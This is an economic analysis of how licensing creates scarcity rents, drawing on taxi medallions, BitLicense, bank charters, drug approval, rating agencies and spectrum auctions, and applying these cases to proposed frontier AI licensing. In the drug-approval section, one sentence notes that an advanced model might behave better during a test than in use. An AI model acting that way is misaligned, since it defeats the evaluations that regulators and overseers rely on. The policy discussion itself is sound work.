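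Buyers' views about political risk seem to have changed as well. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated?* describes a 1994 study of New York medallions. Leasing one out forever would have been worth $240,000 at 5 percent interest, which implies a rent of $12,000 a year, and yet medallions sold for $100,000. If buyers expected no growth in rent, the formula gives h as 7 percent, meaning that they saw a 7 percent chance each year of losing everything. (Some of the gap may just reflect drivers' having to borrow at more than 5 percent.)

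By 2011, the chief executive of Medallion Financial, which lent to medallion buyers, could say that the company had lent over $5 billion to the taxi industry without a loss (Marritz 2011, *Why Taxi Medallions Are Worth More than Ever*). Its business depended on the assumption that prices would never fall much. In the illustrative case, cutting h from 7 percent to zero raises the price from $500,000 to $1.2 million with no change in the rent.

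Bagchi's data for 2009 to 2016 fit the formula fairly well. New York medallion prices rose with taxi revenue and fell as interest rates or Google searches for Uber rose. These are correlations over a short period in which several rules also changed, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### Who got the money

At $1 million each, New York's 13,237 medallions were worth about $13 billion. *New York Taxis* (Rubin 2011) treats that sum as the present value of the rents from limiting the number of cabs. The people who gained most were those who got a license for $10 and kept it, or whose families did. Later buyers would have earned only an ordinary return if they had foreseen how much rents would grow. For decades they evidently didn't foresee all of that growth. Marritz interviewed a driver who had paid about $215,000 in 2003 for a medallion whose asking price was almost $700,000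 eight years later.

Most drivers did not own the cabs they drove. The share of owner-driven cabs fell from about half in 1937 to around 18 percent in 2012, according to Slate (2012), although the aldermen had written the Haas Act partly to prevent monopoly control of the trade. In 2013 a fleet driver took in an average of $332 a shift and paid $123 to lease the cab and medallion. After gasoline and tax, the driver kept $171, or about $18 an hour for a typical shift of nine and a half hours. Bus drivers averaged about $21 an hour plus benefits. With more than 50,000 licensed drivers competing for some 13,000 cabs, owners did not need to pay more than the going wage.

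Lenders also profited from medallions. According to Barlett and Yilmaz, the standard arrangement in New York was a 20 percent down payment and a 15-year loan for the rest, secured by the medallion. Higher prices meant bigger loans, and each sale brought in a new borrower.

### The case for medallions

Schaller and Gilbert found in the mid-1990s that fleet drivers had kept more than half of the 1987 fare increase and about two-thirds of the 1990 increase. This contradicted critics of the medallion, who blamed it for low pay and bad service and said that owners would take any fare increase by raising lease fees. After the 1987 increase, a fleet driver's revenue rose by about $29 a shift and the lease fee by $12.50. A union contract at the older fleets limited how much lease fees could rise, and other owners had to compete with those fleets for drivers.

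Schaller and Gilbert also compared taxi drivers with the drivers of neighborhood car services, a trade open to anyone who qualified. Car service drivers took home $40 to $100 a shift, mostly toward the lower end, while drivers who leased taxis took home $65 to $84, so abolishing the cap would probably not have made drivers rich. That is a weak defense of the cap, because if drivers earn about the same with or without it, the medallion owners' rent comes mainly from riders. Schaller and Gilbert thought that owners' profits were too high and blamed poor service on leasing, which is also how absentee owners collect the rent that the cap creates.

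They make a better point about service quality. Because passengers can't compare cabs on the street, more cabs do not necessarily mean better ones. They cite a study of cities that deregulated their taxis, which found that service improved in only one. But a city can inspect cars and test drivers without limiting their number. Barlett and Yilmaz cite English research which found that limits on taxi numbers led to more expensive vehicles but no noticeable drop in complaints.

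The congestion argument has held up best over time. Auto Rental News reported that ride-hailing vehicles in New York increased from 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018, and that the city responded with another freeze. But the argument supports a limit that officials adjust as traffic, transit and population change, and perhaps apply only at busy times and places, rather than one left at 11,787 for half a century.

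### What a license needs before it carries a price

A license commands a high price only if five conditions hold. The government must issue fewer licenses than suppliers want, and it must keep unlicensed suppliers away from the profitable customers. The license must be transferable and long-lasting, and customers must be reluctant to do without the service. New York's taxi medallions met all five conditions for decades. The AI licenses in current proposals would meet some of them at best.

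Taxi medallion systems differ from most AI licensing proposals mainly in capping the number of licenses. Washington, D.C., licensed taxis for years without a cap and had almost 900 for every 100,000 residents, while New York and Chicago had around 250 or fewer. Most AI proposals resemble Washington's system, so they would not directly give licenses a price like a medallion's. The pause in Senator Sanders's bill would be closer to New York's system. The limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act draft would restrict what each developer does but still let others enter the industry.

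No proposal described so far creates a certificate that one AI company could sell to another, so a buyer would have to acquire the whole company.

The price of a license depends heavily on how long the license lasts. In the illustrative taxi case, the medallion sells for 20 years' rent. Suppose a developer gets approval to release one model, the rent does not grow, and each year there is a 50 percent chance that better models make the approval worthless. At 8 percent interest, the approval is worth about 1.7 years' rent.

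A license can stay valuable even when many competitors operate without one. In 1972 New York had an estimated 15,000 illegal cabs, more than it had medallions. But many of them worked in outlying neighborhoods that yellow cabs served badly, and the best business, street hails in Manhattan, stayed largely protected. Foreign developers and freely downloadable models would similarly reduce the value of an American AI license. How much they reduced it would depend on whether they could win the customers who pay the most, such as large companies and government agencies, some of which may be unwilling or legally unable to use a Chinese model.

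Demand is harder to assess. Economists call demand inelastic when a price increase causes a proportionately smaller drop in purchases. Bagchi cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.6 for Uber rides, so a 10 percent higher fare would reduce rides by only 4 to 6 percent. For AI, the relevant figure is how customers respond when every licensed developer charges more. If they switch from one licensed developer to another, the rent stays within the licensed group, but the group loses it if they make do with an older, unlicensed model. A customer with routine work could probably do that easily, but one who needs the newest model's abilities could not.

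### Shares and takeovers

If an AI license did produce a rent, its value might not be visible in a market for licenses, but would be part of the company's value. For example, a hypothetical developer might make $10 billion a year in profit, $2 billion of it only because qualified rivals cannot get a license. If investors want a 10 percent return, expect that $2 billion to grow by 3 percent a year, and think there is a 13 percent chance each year of losing it, the license is worth $10 billion under the formula. With a billion shares outstanding, that is $10 a share. In a private company, the same value would be part of the price investors pay in a funding round.

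The gain would go to whoever owned the shares when investors first expected the restriction, including employees with stock. People who bought later would pay a price that already included the gain, as medallion buyers did. Workers might do better than taxi drivers because leading AI researchers are scarce, and a licensed company might have to share the rent through higher pay to keep them. Chip suppliers could also bargain for some of the rent.

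Economists could look for the rent by measuring how share prices react to unexpected news about licensing, but the results would be hard to interpret. A new license also brings compliance costs, may reduce the risk of a ruinous accident, and may lead investors to conclude that officials consider the models very powerful. A rise in licensed companies' shares would be better evidence of a rent if well-qualified companies still waiting for a license lost value on the same day.

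A takeover could show a license's value more directly. A company that couldn't get a license might buy a licensed company and pay more than its staff, computers and models were worth on their own. Canceling the license when a company changes owners would remove that premium, but the existing shareholders would still collect the rent for as long as they kept the company, much as San Francisco's drivers did with permits they couldn't sell.

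Even a standards license can command such a premium, but only up to a limit. Suppose an applicant needs two years and $300 million to qualify, and expects to make a profit of $500 million a year once it is in business. Ignoring interest, it would pay at most about $1.3 billion extra for a company that already has a license, because qualifying on its own would cost $300 million plus two years of lost profit. If the regulator took one year to decide instead of two, the limit would fall to $800 million. Under a quota there is no such limit, because an applicant can meet every requirement and still be refused.

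## How safety licensing limits entry without a fixed number

The harder a standards license is to get, the more it is worth to the companies that already have one. New York State's BitLicense shows that a license can be hard to get even without a cap. Since 2015, companies that hold or exchange virtual currency for New Yorkers have needed a BitLicense from the state's Department of Financial Services, which had issued five by May 2018. *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018) quotes a spokesperson as saying that there was no cap on licenses and "no specific timeline".

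### Four ways to run out of licenses

A standards license can become scarce because complying is expensive, because officials are slow or have wide freedom to refuse, or because there are too few private auditors to give the approval applicants need.

Every applicant has to pay for tests, lawyers and record-keeping, and much of the cost is the same whether the applicant expects a thousand customers or ten million. Official fees are often a small part of this fixed compliance cost. For a new American bank, the median state filing fee is $3,000, while the median initial capital requirement is $1.5 million.

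Slow review costs applicants money even if they are eventually approved. A newcomer has to pay its staff while earning nothing, while an established firm can keep selling its existing products. In *Why the biggest players in crypto are worried about Adrienne Harris* (Schwartz, 2023), a New York crypto founder said the company couldn't spend three years burning its capital on legal fees and was considering the Cayman Islands instead.

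Official discretion adds a risk that an applicant cannot always reduce by spending more. A company can prepare for a difficult test if it knows the pass mark, but if officials can refuse for unpublished reasons or not reply at all, its investors have to guess whether it will get a license.

A shortage of auditors can delay applicants even when the agency itself works quickly. If the agency also licenses the auditors, its decisions about them limit entry to the industry they audit.

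### How many firms fit in a market

A standard model of competition shows how much these costs matter. Customers spend a total of S dollars a year on a product, whatever its price. Each of n identical firms chooses how much to produce at a cost of c per unit. When a firm produces more, the price falls on all its units, so it stops expanding while the price is still above c. The price settles at c × n/(n − 1), which makes the profit margin 1/n of the price. Each firm takes in S/n and keeps 1/n of that, so its yearly profit before fixed cost is S/n².

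If each firm also has a fixed cost of F a year, new firms enter until S/n² has fallen to F. The number that fits is therefore

n = √(S/F).

A market with $100 billion in spending and a fixed cost of $4 billion per firm can support five firms. The table shows the effect of adding licensing costs in that market and in a much smaller one.

| Market and added cost | Fixed cost per firm | Firms that fit | Price relative to unit cost |
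|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion market, no license | $4 billion | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| Same, with $100 million of compliance cost | $4.1 billion | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Same, with $2.25 billion of delay and uncertainty | $6.25 billion | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| $500 million niche, no license | $20 million | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| Same, with $100 million of compliance cost | $120 million | 2.0 | about 2 |

In the large market, a cost of $100 million a year barely matters. Each of the five firms would lose that much, but on revenue of $20 billion they could probably save it elsewhere. In the niche, the same cost drives out three of the five firms and raises the price by about 60 percent.

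Uncertainty about approval, or a long wait for it, can deter a newcomer as much as a license fee of $2.25 billion, which no legislature would set. If a developer has to spend its $4 billion before learning whether the regulator will approve, and puts its chances at 64 percent, it needs a profit of $6.25 billion from approval to break even, or $2.25 billion more than it spent. A nine-month wait has the same effect if the model would otherwise have earned steadily for 25 months, because only 64 percent of those earnings remain. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited preview, which would be less than 2 percent of such a model's earning life.

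These costs do not necessarily make the surviving firms rich. The two niche firms each earn $125 million before a fixed cost of $120 million, so nearly all of the higher price goes to compliance and each firm keeps $5 million. If one of them had qualified under older rules and still had a fixed cost of $20 million, it would keep $105 million. Strict standards produce a license rent mainly when incumbents pay less to comply than newcomers do.

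Legislators setting thresholds should compare the cost of compliance with the costs a firm already has. A rule that the largest AI developers can afford may still put most of the companies making, for example, specialized biology models out of business. Exempting small companies avoids that but, like the FRONTIER Act's revenue thresholds, could let a dangerous model go unexamined. It makes more sense to decide whether to examine a model based on how dangerous it is, and to set the company's share of the cost based on its size.

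The model leaves out a lot, including differences between products and foreign suppliers, but it shows why a fall in the number of firms doesn't prove there is a licensing problem. If the fixed cost of developing a competitive AI model rose from $4 billion to $16 billion while customers' spending stayed the same, the number of firms the market could support would halve even without licensing.

### Why Americans stopped starting banks

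Banking is a large-scale example of this difficulty. American law doesn't cap the number of banks. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that investors started an average of 185 banks a year from 1960 to 2006 but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. The financial crisis and many new rules came between those periods. In 2009, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) extended the period of extra scrutiny for new state banks under its supervision from three years to seven.

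The drop in new national bank charters came mostly from fewer applications, not more refusals. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, lists yearly totals in *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). From 1990 to 2007 it received 1,194 applications, about 66 a year, and approved 997. From 2011 to 2024 it received 48, between three and four a year, and approved 25. The approval rate fell from about 84 percent to 52 percent, while applications per year fell by 95 percent. A regulator's refusal rate is therefore a very poor measure of how many firms its license keeps out.

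It is much harder to establish why they didn't apply. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) used almost 118,000 observations, each covering one county in one year between 1976 and 2013, to estimate how population, income, interest rates and changes in banking law affect the number of new banks. Their model predicts 143 new banks given the economy of 2006, and 35 given the weak economy of 2013 and no new regulation, so about three-quarters of the decline would have happened without it. But when they kept the healthy economy of 2006 and added whatever else had changed from 2010 on, the prediction fell to seven.

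Those effects overlap, because a poor economy and a new rule can each deter the same investor. The new rules also coincided with near-zero interest rates and a greater fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich therefore concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to more than 90 percent of it. Existing banks also cut back sharply on opening branches in new areas, which is some evidence against rules aimed at new banks as the cause.

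Low interest rates became less convincing as the main explanation in 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5 percent and the OCC still got only five applications. Jones and colleagues studied national data from 1960 to 2023 and found that technology mattered most, probably because a bank with a good app can serve a distant town without opening a branch there. In their model, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical-sized change) in business spending on information technology means 88 fewer new banks a year. An increase of one standard deviation in opening capital means 57 fewer, and in their measure of regulation, 34 fewer.

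That study has weaknesses too. It rests on 64 yearly observations, and technology spending grew over most of the period, so the estimate may include the effects of other things that grew at the same time. It measures regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers the whole economy. Jones and colleagues give two estimates of how many more banks a year lighter regulation and lower capital requirements would together produce under recent conditions: 13, and five to six. Either increase would leave the country far below 185.

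A change of attitude at the OCC has since provided a rough test of how a regulator's discretion affects entry. In August 2026 its head, Jonathan Gould, said that earlier regulators had signaled that applicants "need not apply". The OCC (2026) reports that it now decides many applications within 120 days, and that it received 18 applications in 2025 and 22 in the first seven months of 2026. Gould was promoting his own policy, and crypto companies had other reasons to want charters, but the friendlier reception very likely played some part in the increase. Bank Director reports that the increase came mainly from crypto companies, with some interest from online lenders, and that few people want to start a traditional community bank, so the license was probably not the main obstacle for those banks.

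Regulators had reason to be wary of new banks. During the crisis, new banks failed at more than twice the rate of small established ones, according to the National Law Review. American Banker reports that the 1,042 community banks that opened between 2000 and 2008 took on riskier assets. The FDIC later planned to cut the period of extra scrutiny from seven years back to three. Hardly any banks opened under the seven-year rule, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether it made new banks safer.

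### What the BitLicense kept out

The BitLicense is clearer evidence than bank charters because companies could leave New York and keep operating in other states under the same market conditions. CoinDesk counted 22 applications in the first round and 15 companies that stopped operating in the state. Fortune (2015) described startups with New York offices hiring moving trucks. The exchange Kraken also left but kept serving customers elsewhere.

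Companies that stayed waited a long time. By June 2016 the department had received 26 applications, approved two and denied two. Genesis, a trading firm that was already a registered broker-dealer, applied in August 2015 and got its license in May 2018. The payments company BitPay submitted what it thought were its final documents, but the financial quarter ended before the department replied, and BitPay had to submit its paperwork again. Japan, also a strict regulator, introduced a license for crypto exchanges in April 2017 and had issued 16 by the start of 2018.

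Slow processing added to the burden of the written requirements. A lawyer for Coinsource, which operated Bitcoin ATMs, told Wieczner that no single demand was unreasonable but that three years was too long for the process. Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016) blamed the departure of the department's chief for leaving licensing in limbo. Adrienne Harris, who took over the department in 2021, described the crypto team she inherited as skeletal and expanded it to more than 50 people. Carlton Fields' *New York's Relaxed BitLicense Could Still Take Lessons From Wyoming's Permissive Approach* puts the legal fees for an application at more than $100,000. Most funded startups could afford that if they weren't also paying for years of waiting.

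In 2020 the department introduced a conditional license for newcomers that work with an existing licensee. Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) gives PayPal's partnership with Paxos as the standard example. The conditional license made entry quicker, but it also let established companies choose which newcomers to help, and presumably charge them for it. By April 2023, 33 companies had either a BitLicense or a trust charter, a related permit with broader powers.

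CoinDesk (2025) reports that Harris defends this system by saying that FTX, Voyager and Celsius did not pass New York's test and so couldn't do business there. All three collapsed in 2022, and keeping them out spared New Yorkers losses. It is less clear how much credit the test deserves, because FTX's American arm applied for a trust charter in May 2022, six months before FTX failed. Since an honest applicant could wait three years, the department might not have approved FTX by then even if its application had looked perfect.

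Approval did not guarantee quality either. Genesis surrendered its license in January 2024 and paid the department $8 million over failures in its compliance program. That month the state comptroller published an audit that found "limited assurance" of adequate oversight. Accounting Today's *NY comptroller criticizes regulator's crypto oversight prowess* explains that one applicant received its license four years after its money-laundering risk assessment, so officials could have approved it on outdated information. The department called the criticism unwarranted and said it had fixed the problems. An AI model's abilities can change with an update, so even a four-month-old test might be out of date.

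### Reactors, drugs and video games

Nuclear power shows how large a fixed compliance cost can become. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its design for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It applied at the end of 2016, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale and a group of Utah utilities still canceled the first project that November, after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

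American utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had dried up before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive, although people often blame the rules that followed the accident. Regulators had also been tightening the rules before 1979, so the timing doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to items such as supervising workers, and only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings to safety regulation.

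No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. Licensing is probably part of the reason, but utilities also burned coal in place of reactors they didn't build, and air pollution from coal kills people. An AI regulator would face the same problem if customers who couldn't get a new American model turned to an untested foreign one.

Drug approval has a stronger safety record. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide instead of approving it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, but the United States largely escaped. The delay protected people, as it may have with FTX, but Kelsey delayed because she had specific doubts.

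Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs were effective, not only safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had cut new drugs from more than 40 a year to about 16. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the decline had other causes too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same requirement. Over the 1960s, new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The thalidomide case doesn't justify that extra cost, because Kelsey had already blocked the drug under the older safety law.

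China's freezes on video game approvals are the closest of these cases to a sudden pause in AI releases. Publishers can't charge for a game in China until the government approves it. Officials approved more than 9,000 games in 2017, stopped from March to December 2018 during a reorganization, and stopped again from July 2021 to April 2022. They approved only 512 in 2022. In August 2018, during the first freeze, the government announced that it would control the total number of games, which turned a review of content into something close to a quota with an unpublished limit.

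Chinese media reported that about 14,000 game-related companies closed in the second half of 2021, compared with 18,000 in all of 2020, when approvals were running normally. The closure rate therefore rose by a little over half. The government had also just restricted minors to three hours of online games a week, so the increase can't all be attributed to the approval freeze.

Publishers could keep selling games that were approved before the freeze on new ones. Domestic game revenue at Tencent, the largest publisher, rose 6 percent in 2021 and fell 4 percent in 2022. The freeze's benefit to children is doubtful, because they could still play the existing games. Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier limit on minors' playing time and found no evidence that it had reduced heavy play.

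### Where drug-style approval fits AI

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind a regulator that requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell call this approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They list the conditions that make it work for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

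| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined product | A specific molecule | A model that its developer and others can keep modifying |
| Identifiable companies | Known sponsors that file the applications | Known leading developers, but many companies that adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, observed in many patients | Harms that nobody may have seen before, with no reliable probabilities |
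| Visible testing | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Mostly private tests with inconsistent documentation |
| Visible development | Hard to market a new drug secretly | Large training runs that data-center operators could detect, but smaller or foreign ones that they might miss |
| Little danger before approval | Failed drugs mostly stay on the shelf | Models that thieves can steal before release |

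Drug approval most resembles frontier AI licensing in the incentives it creates. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable one needs the regulator's next approval and has a reason to behave well. Frontier developers replace their models even faster. The regulator's power to refuse approval also leads a company to run more tests than it otherwise would, and those tests usually cost more than the regulator's decision.

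The comparison with FDA drug approval is weakest when it comes to testing for catastrophe. A drug trial can count cases of liver damage, but nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe to count the deaths. Testers also tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell cite the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better during a test than in use. A regulator could still require good security and stop a model that failed a test, but it would have much less reason than the FDA to treat a pass as proof of safety.

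They suggest that approval regulation may be feasible partly because officials can keep track of an industry with few companies. Large companies also have the staff to produce the documents, while cheaper training would bring in smaller developers that find compliance harder. A regulator might therefore welcome the concentration that its own rules encourage, because it makes the work manageable.

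Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles are permanent. American drug law started in 1906 by letting regulators remove products already on sale. A general requirement for approval before sale came in the 1930s, after drug science had advanced. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure under lighter AI rules. Carpenter and Ezell concede that starting with lighter rules is a poor plan if the world can't recover from the first serious accident.

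Regulators still need to monitor products after approving them. By five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had completed 26 of 85 follow-up studies they had promised for those drugs. An AI regulator with the same record would miss many of the changes that developers and customers make to a model after its release.

### Rating agencies as a warning about AI auditors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that certain financial rules would count only the ratings of agencies it officially recognized. It began with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and published no clear criteria for joining them. It had recognized four more by 1992, but mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

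Official recognition protected a position the three agencies already held. They had been rating bonds since the early twentieth century, and investors knew their scales. Congress opened the system in 2006 by setting out requirements and giving the SEC 90 days to act on an application. The number of recognized agencies rose to about ten, yet the same three still account for around 95 percent of outstanding ratings. Recognition probably made it harder for rivals to build a reputation during the decades when having one mattered most, and removing the barrier later was not enough to undo that.

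The three agencies did their job badly before the 2008 crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Issuers chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. More competition may make this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that in industries and years where Fitch had gained more of the market, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were worse at predicting default.

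The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations could have the same problem in a much smaller market. Only about five developers would be large enough to need one. If each paid $20 million a year and a verifier had fixed costs of $25 million, the market would have room for two verifiers under the entry model. With five clients split between them, a verifier would typically lose about 40 percent of its revenue if one left. A rating agency had thousands of issuers as clients, so each accounted for a much smaller share of its revenue.

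The bill fixes several of the SEC's mistakes by stating its license criteria and making revocation mandatory. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, verifiers would get unredacted records whenever they needed them, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the verifiers' market and their independence from the AI industry. But each developer would still hire its own verifier, much as issuers chose their rating agencies. Revocation is also a weak threat when there are only two verifiers, because closing one would leave every large developer dependent on the other.

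The consequences of a shortage of verifiers would depend on which bill became law. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that couldn't find a verifier could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but the bill doesn't require the verifier's approval before release. Under the MONITOR Act, which does, a backlog at two or three verifiers could keep a finished model off the market, and all of them might already be busy with a newcomer's competitors.

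## How scarce licenses are handed out

When qualified applicants outnumber licenses, the method of choosing among them determines who collects the license rent and how much applicants waste pursuing it. American radio spectrum is useful for comparing methods because the federal government has assigned it by hearing, lottery and auction.

### Choosing by hearing

Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. The Radio Act of 1927 put a federal commission in charge of the airwaves and required it to grant free licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over in 1934. After a 1945 Supreme Court ruling, it had to consider competing applications for the same frequency together, in a comparative hearing where each applicant tried to show that it would serve the public best.

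The applicants were often hard to tell apart. Under a 1965 policy, the FCC favored applicants who owned few other media outlets and promised to run the station themselves. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owner-managers because the FCC had no real evidence that they ran better stations. By then, applicants had spent decades paying lawyers to assemble groups of owners who fit the criteria.

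Vague criteria also left room for favors. In 1943 Lady Bird Johnson, whose husband Lyndon was then a congressman, paid $17,500 for a struggling radio station in Austin. The FCC soon let it move to a better frequency and broadcast at night, and it became the basis of the family's fortune. Lyndon Johnson denied using his influence. The evidence of favoritism was stronger in Miami, where the FCC awarded a television channel to a subsidiary of National Airlines in 1957. Congressional investigators found that one commissioner, Richard Mack, had taken money from a lawyer working for the airline. Mack resigned, and the FCC later took the channel back.

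The winner of a hearing paid nothing for the frequency but could later sell the station at a price that included the frequency's value.

Ronald Coase, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, criticized this system in 1959. He argued that the government could instead define clear rights to frequencies, sell them to the highest bidders, and let the buyers resell them. When he proposed this to the FCC, a commissioner asked him whether he was joking. The system's defenders said that the government had to choose who used frequencies because they were scarce. Coase replied that land and labor are scarce too, and that prices ration them without hearings. He blamed the interference of the 1920s on the lack of clear rights to frequencies.

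Congress did not authorize auctions of radio spectrum licenses until 1993. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* attributes the delay partly to regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters. A company that buys its frequency has less need to please officials than one that gets it from them for free.

### What the losers spend

The economist Gordon Tullock modeled this kind of competition as a lottery in which losers don't get their money back. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the rivals' total spending. The Cato Institute applies the model to Washington, where a firm that loses a contract cannot recover what it spent on lobbyists and offices.

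Suppose n identical rivals want a license worth V. If one of them spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected gain is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

Another dollar of spending raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so it keeps spending until V × Y/(x + Y)² has fallen to 1. Because the rivals are identical, they all spend the same amount, and Y equals (n − 1)x. Each therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

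V(n − 1)/n.

Five rivals for a $1 billion license spend $160 million each, or $800 million in total. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 million, so each expects to gain only $40 million. Opening the contest to more applicants makes it fairer but wastes more money, since total spending rises from $500 million with two rivals to $900 million with ten.

Some of this spending may be useful. Rivals may give officials information that helps them choose, and a developer that improves its security to win an AI license is more secure even if it doesn't get the license. The waste is greatest when applicants spend on things that matter only to the officials.

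The license can also go to a less efficient firm. Palda (1999), in *Improper Selection of High-cost Producers in the Rent-Seeking Contest*, adds the resulting loss to the money spent on lobbying. For example, suppose an efficient firm could earn $1 billion from a license and a less efficient one $600 million. In Tullock's contest, they spend a total of $375 million, and the less efficient firm still wins 37.5 percent of the time. This adds an average loss of $150 million. The loss is larger if the less efficient firm is better at lobbying.

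In the 1974 article that gave rent-seeking its name, Anne Krueger estimated that rents from government controls came to 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, mostly from import licenses. She put rents from import licenses alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. The waste equals these rents only if firms spend the full value of the rents competing for them, as Krueger's model assumed. In Tullock's model, ten equal rivals would waste 90 percent of that value.

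Krueger also described how firms wasted the money. India gave some manufacturers import licenses in proportion to their factories' capacity, so a firm could have reason to build another factory even while its existing one was partly idle.

### The cellular lotteries

In the early 1980s the FCC decided to license two cellular telephone companies in each area, one of them usually the local telephone company. It began with comparative hearings for the 30 largest cities, but these were so slow that it switched to lotteries for most other areas.

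Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many from people who had paid a firm to prepare the paperwork and did not intend to run a telephone company. In 1989 one group of winners sold its Cape Cod license to Southwestern Bell for $41 million.

Suppose an application cost $500. With 10,000 entrants, a chance at the $41 million Cape Cod license was worth $4,100, so more people had a reason to enter. Entering would stop being worthwhile only at 82,000 applications, when entrants would together be spending as much as the license was worth. If the $500 were a fee paid to the government, this would be a raffle that raised public money, but money spent preparing applications pays for work that nobody needs.

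In a 1993 article, the economists Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels treated these costs as evidence of large-scale rent-seeking. The paperwork did little to determine who ran the networks, because winners could resell their licenses. Companies such as McCaw Cellular bought licenses to assemble larger networks, and AT&T paid about $11.5 billion for McCaw in 1994. The lotteries were harder to corrupt than hearings and somewhat faster, but they gave the rent to people who had only filled in an application.

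### Auctions, and a bidder that couldn't pay

The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994 and sold ten nationwide paging licenses for $617 million. Companies bid on all the licenses at the same time, in rounds, until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. This let a company switch to another license if the first became too expensive. FCC auctions have since raised more than $200 billion.

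An auction turns most of the waste in Tullock's contest into public revenue. Five identical bidders would push the price of the $1 billion license close to $1 billion, and the four losers would pay only the cost of preparing their bids. Auctions were also faster. The FCC reported in 1997 that awarding licenses had taken about two years by hearing, more than a year by lottery and under eight months by auction.

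The FCC's most famous failure came from letting bidders pay later. Congress wanted small businesses to have a share of the market, so in 1996 the commission reserved a set of mobile licenses for them. Winning bidders paid 10 percent up front and had ten years to pay the rest. NextWave, a new company, bid $4.7 billion for 63 licenses and paid about $500 million. The licenses then lost market value, and NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

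The FCC canceled NextWave's licenses and auctioned them again in 2001 for nearly $16 billion. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation had violated bankruptcy law. NextWave kept the licenses, then returned some in a settlement and sold others to established carriers for billions of dollars. Much of the spectrum had sat unused for years.

The installment plan had made bidding much less risky for NextWave. If the licenses rose in value, the company would keep the gain, and if they fell, it could leave much of the loss to the government. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with an unpaid bill instead of an accident, so a high bid may only mean that the bidder does not expect to bear the full cost.

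### What an auction leaves in place

Auctions assign spectrum to productive firms, reduce rent-seeking and raise money for the public. *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design* (Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini, 2011) argues that economists and officials pay too much attention to the revenue, when consumers gain far more from good, cheap phone service. Estimates for the first American cellular licenses put consumers' yearly gain at ten or more times the producers'.

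A government that wants revenue may therefore create too few licenses. In the invented taxi market described earlier, a city auctioning permits would raise the most money by allowing half as many rides as an open market would provide. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) argue in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* that rules favoring monopoly in phone markets push up license prices and leave the public worse off. The state collects the rent in an auction, but customers still pay the higher price that scarcity causes.

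The winner of an auction also isn't necessarily the safest bidder. Suppose a careful AI developer could earn $5 billion from a license after paying for good safeguards. A careless rival could earn $6.5 billion but would impose an expected $4 billion of harm on others that it would never have to pay for. The careless developer can outbid the careful one, although its project is worth $2.5 billion less to society.

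Restricting the auction to developers that meet a safety standard would reduce this problem but not end it, because a developer that expects to get around the standard can still afford to outbid one that expects to comply. How much the restriction helps depends on how well tests and inspections enforce the standard.

### A license that loses value to its holder

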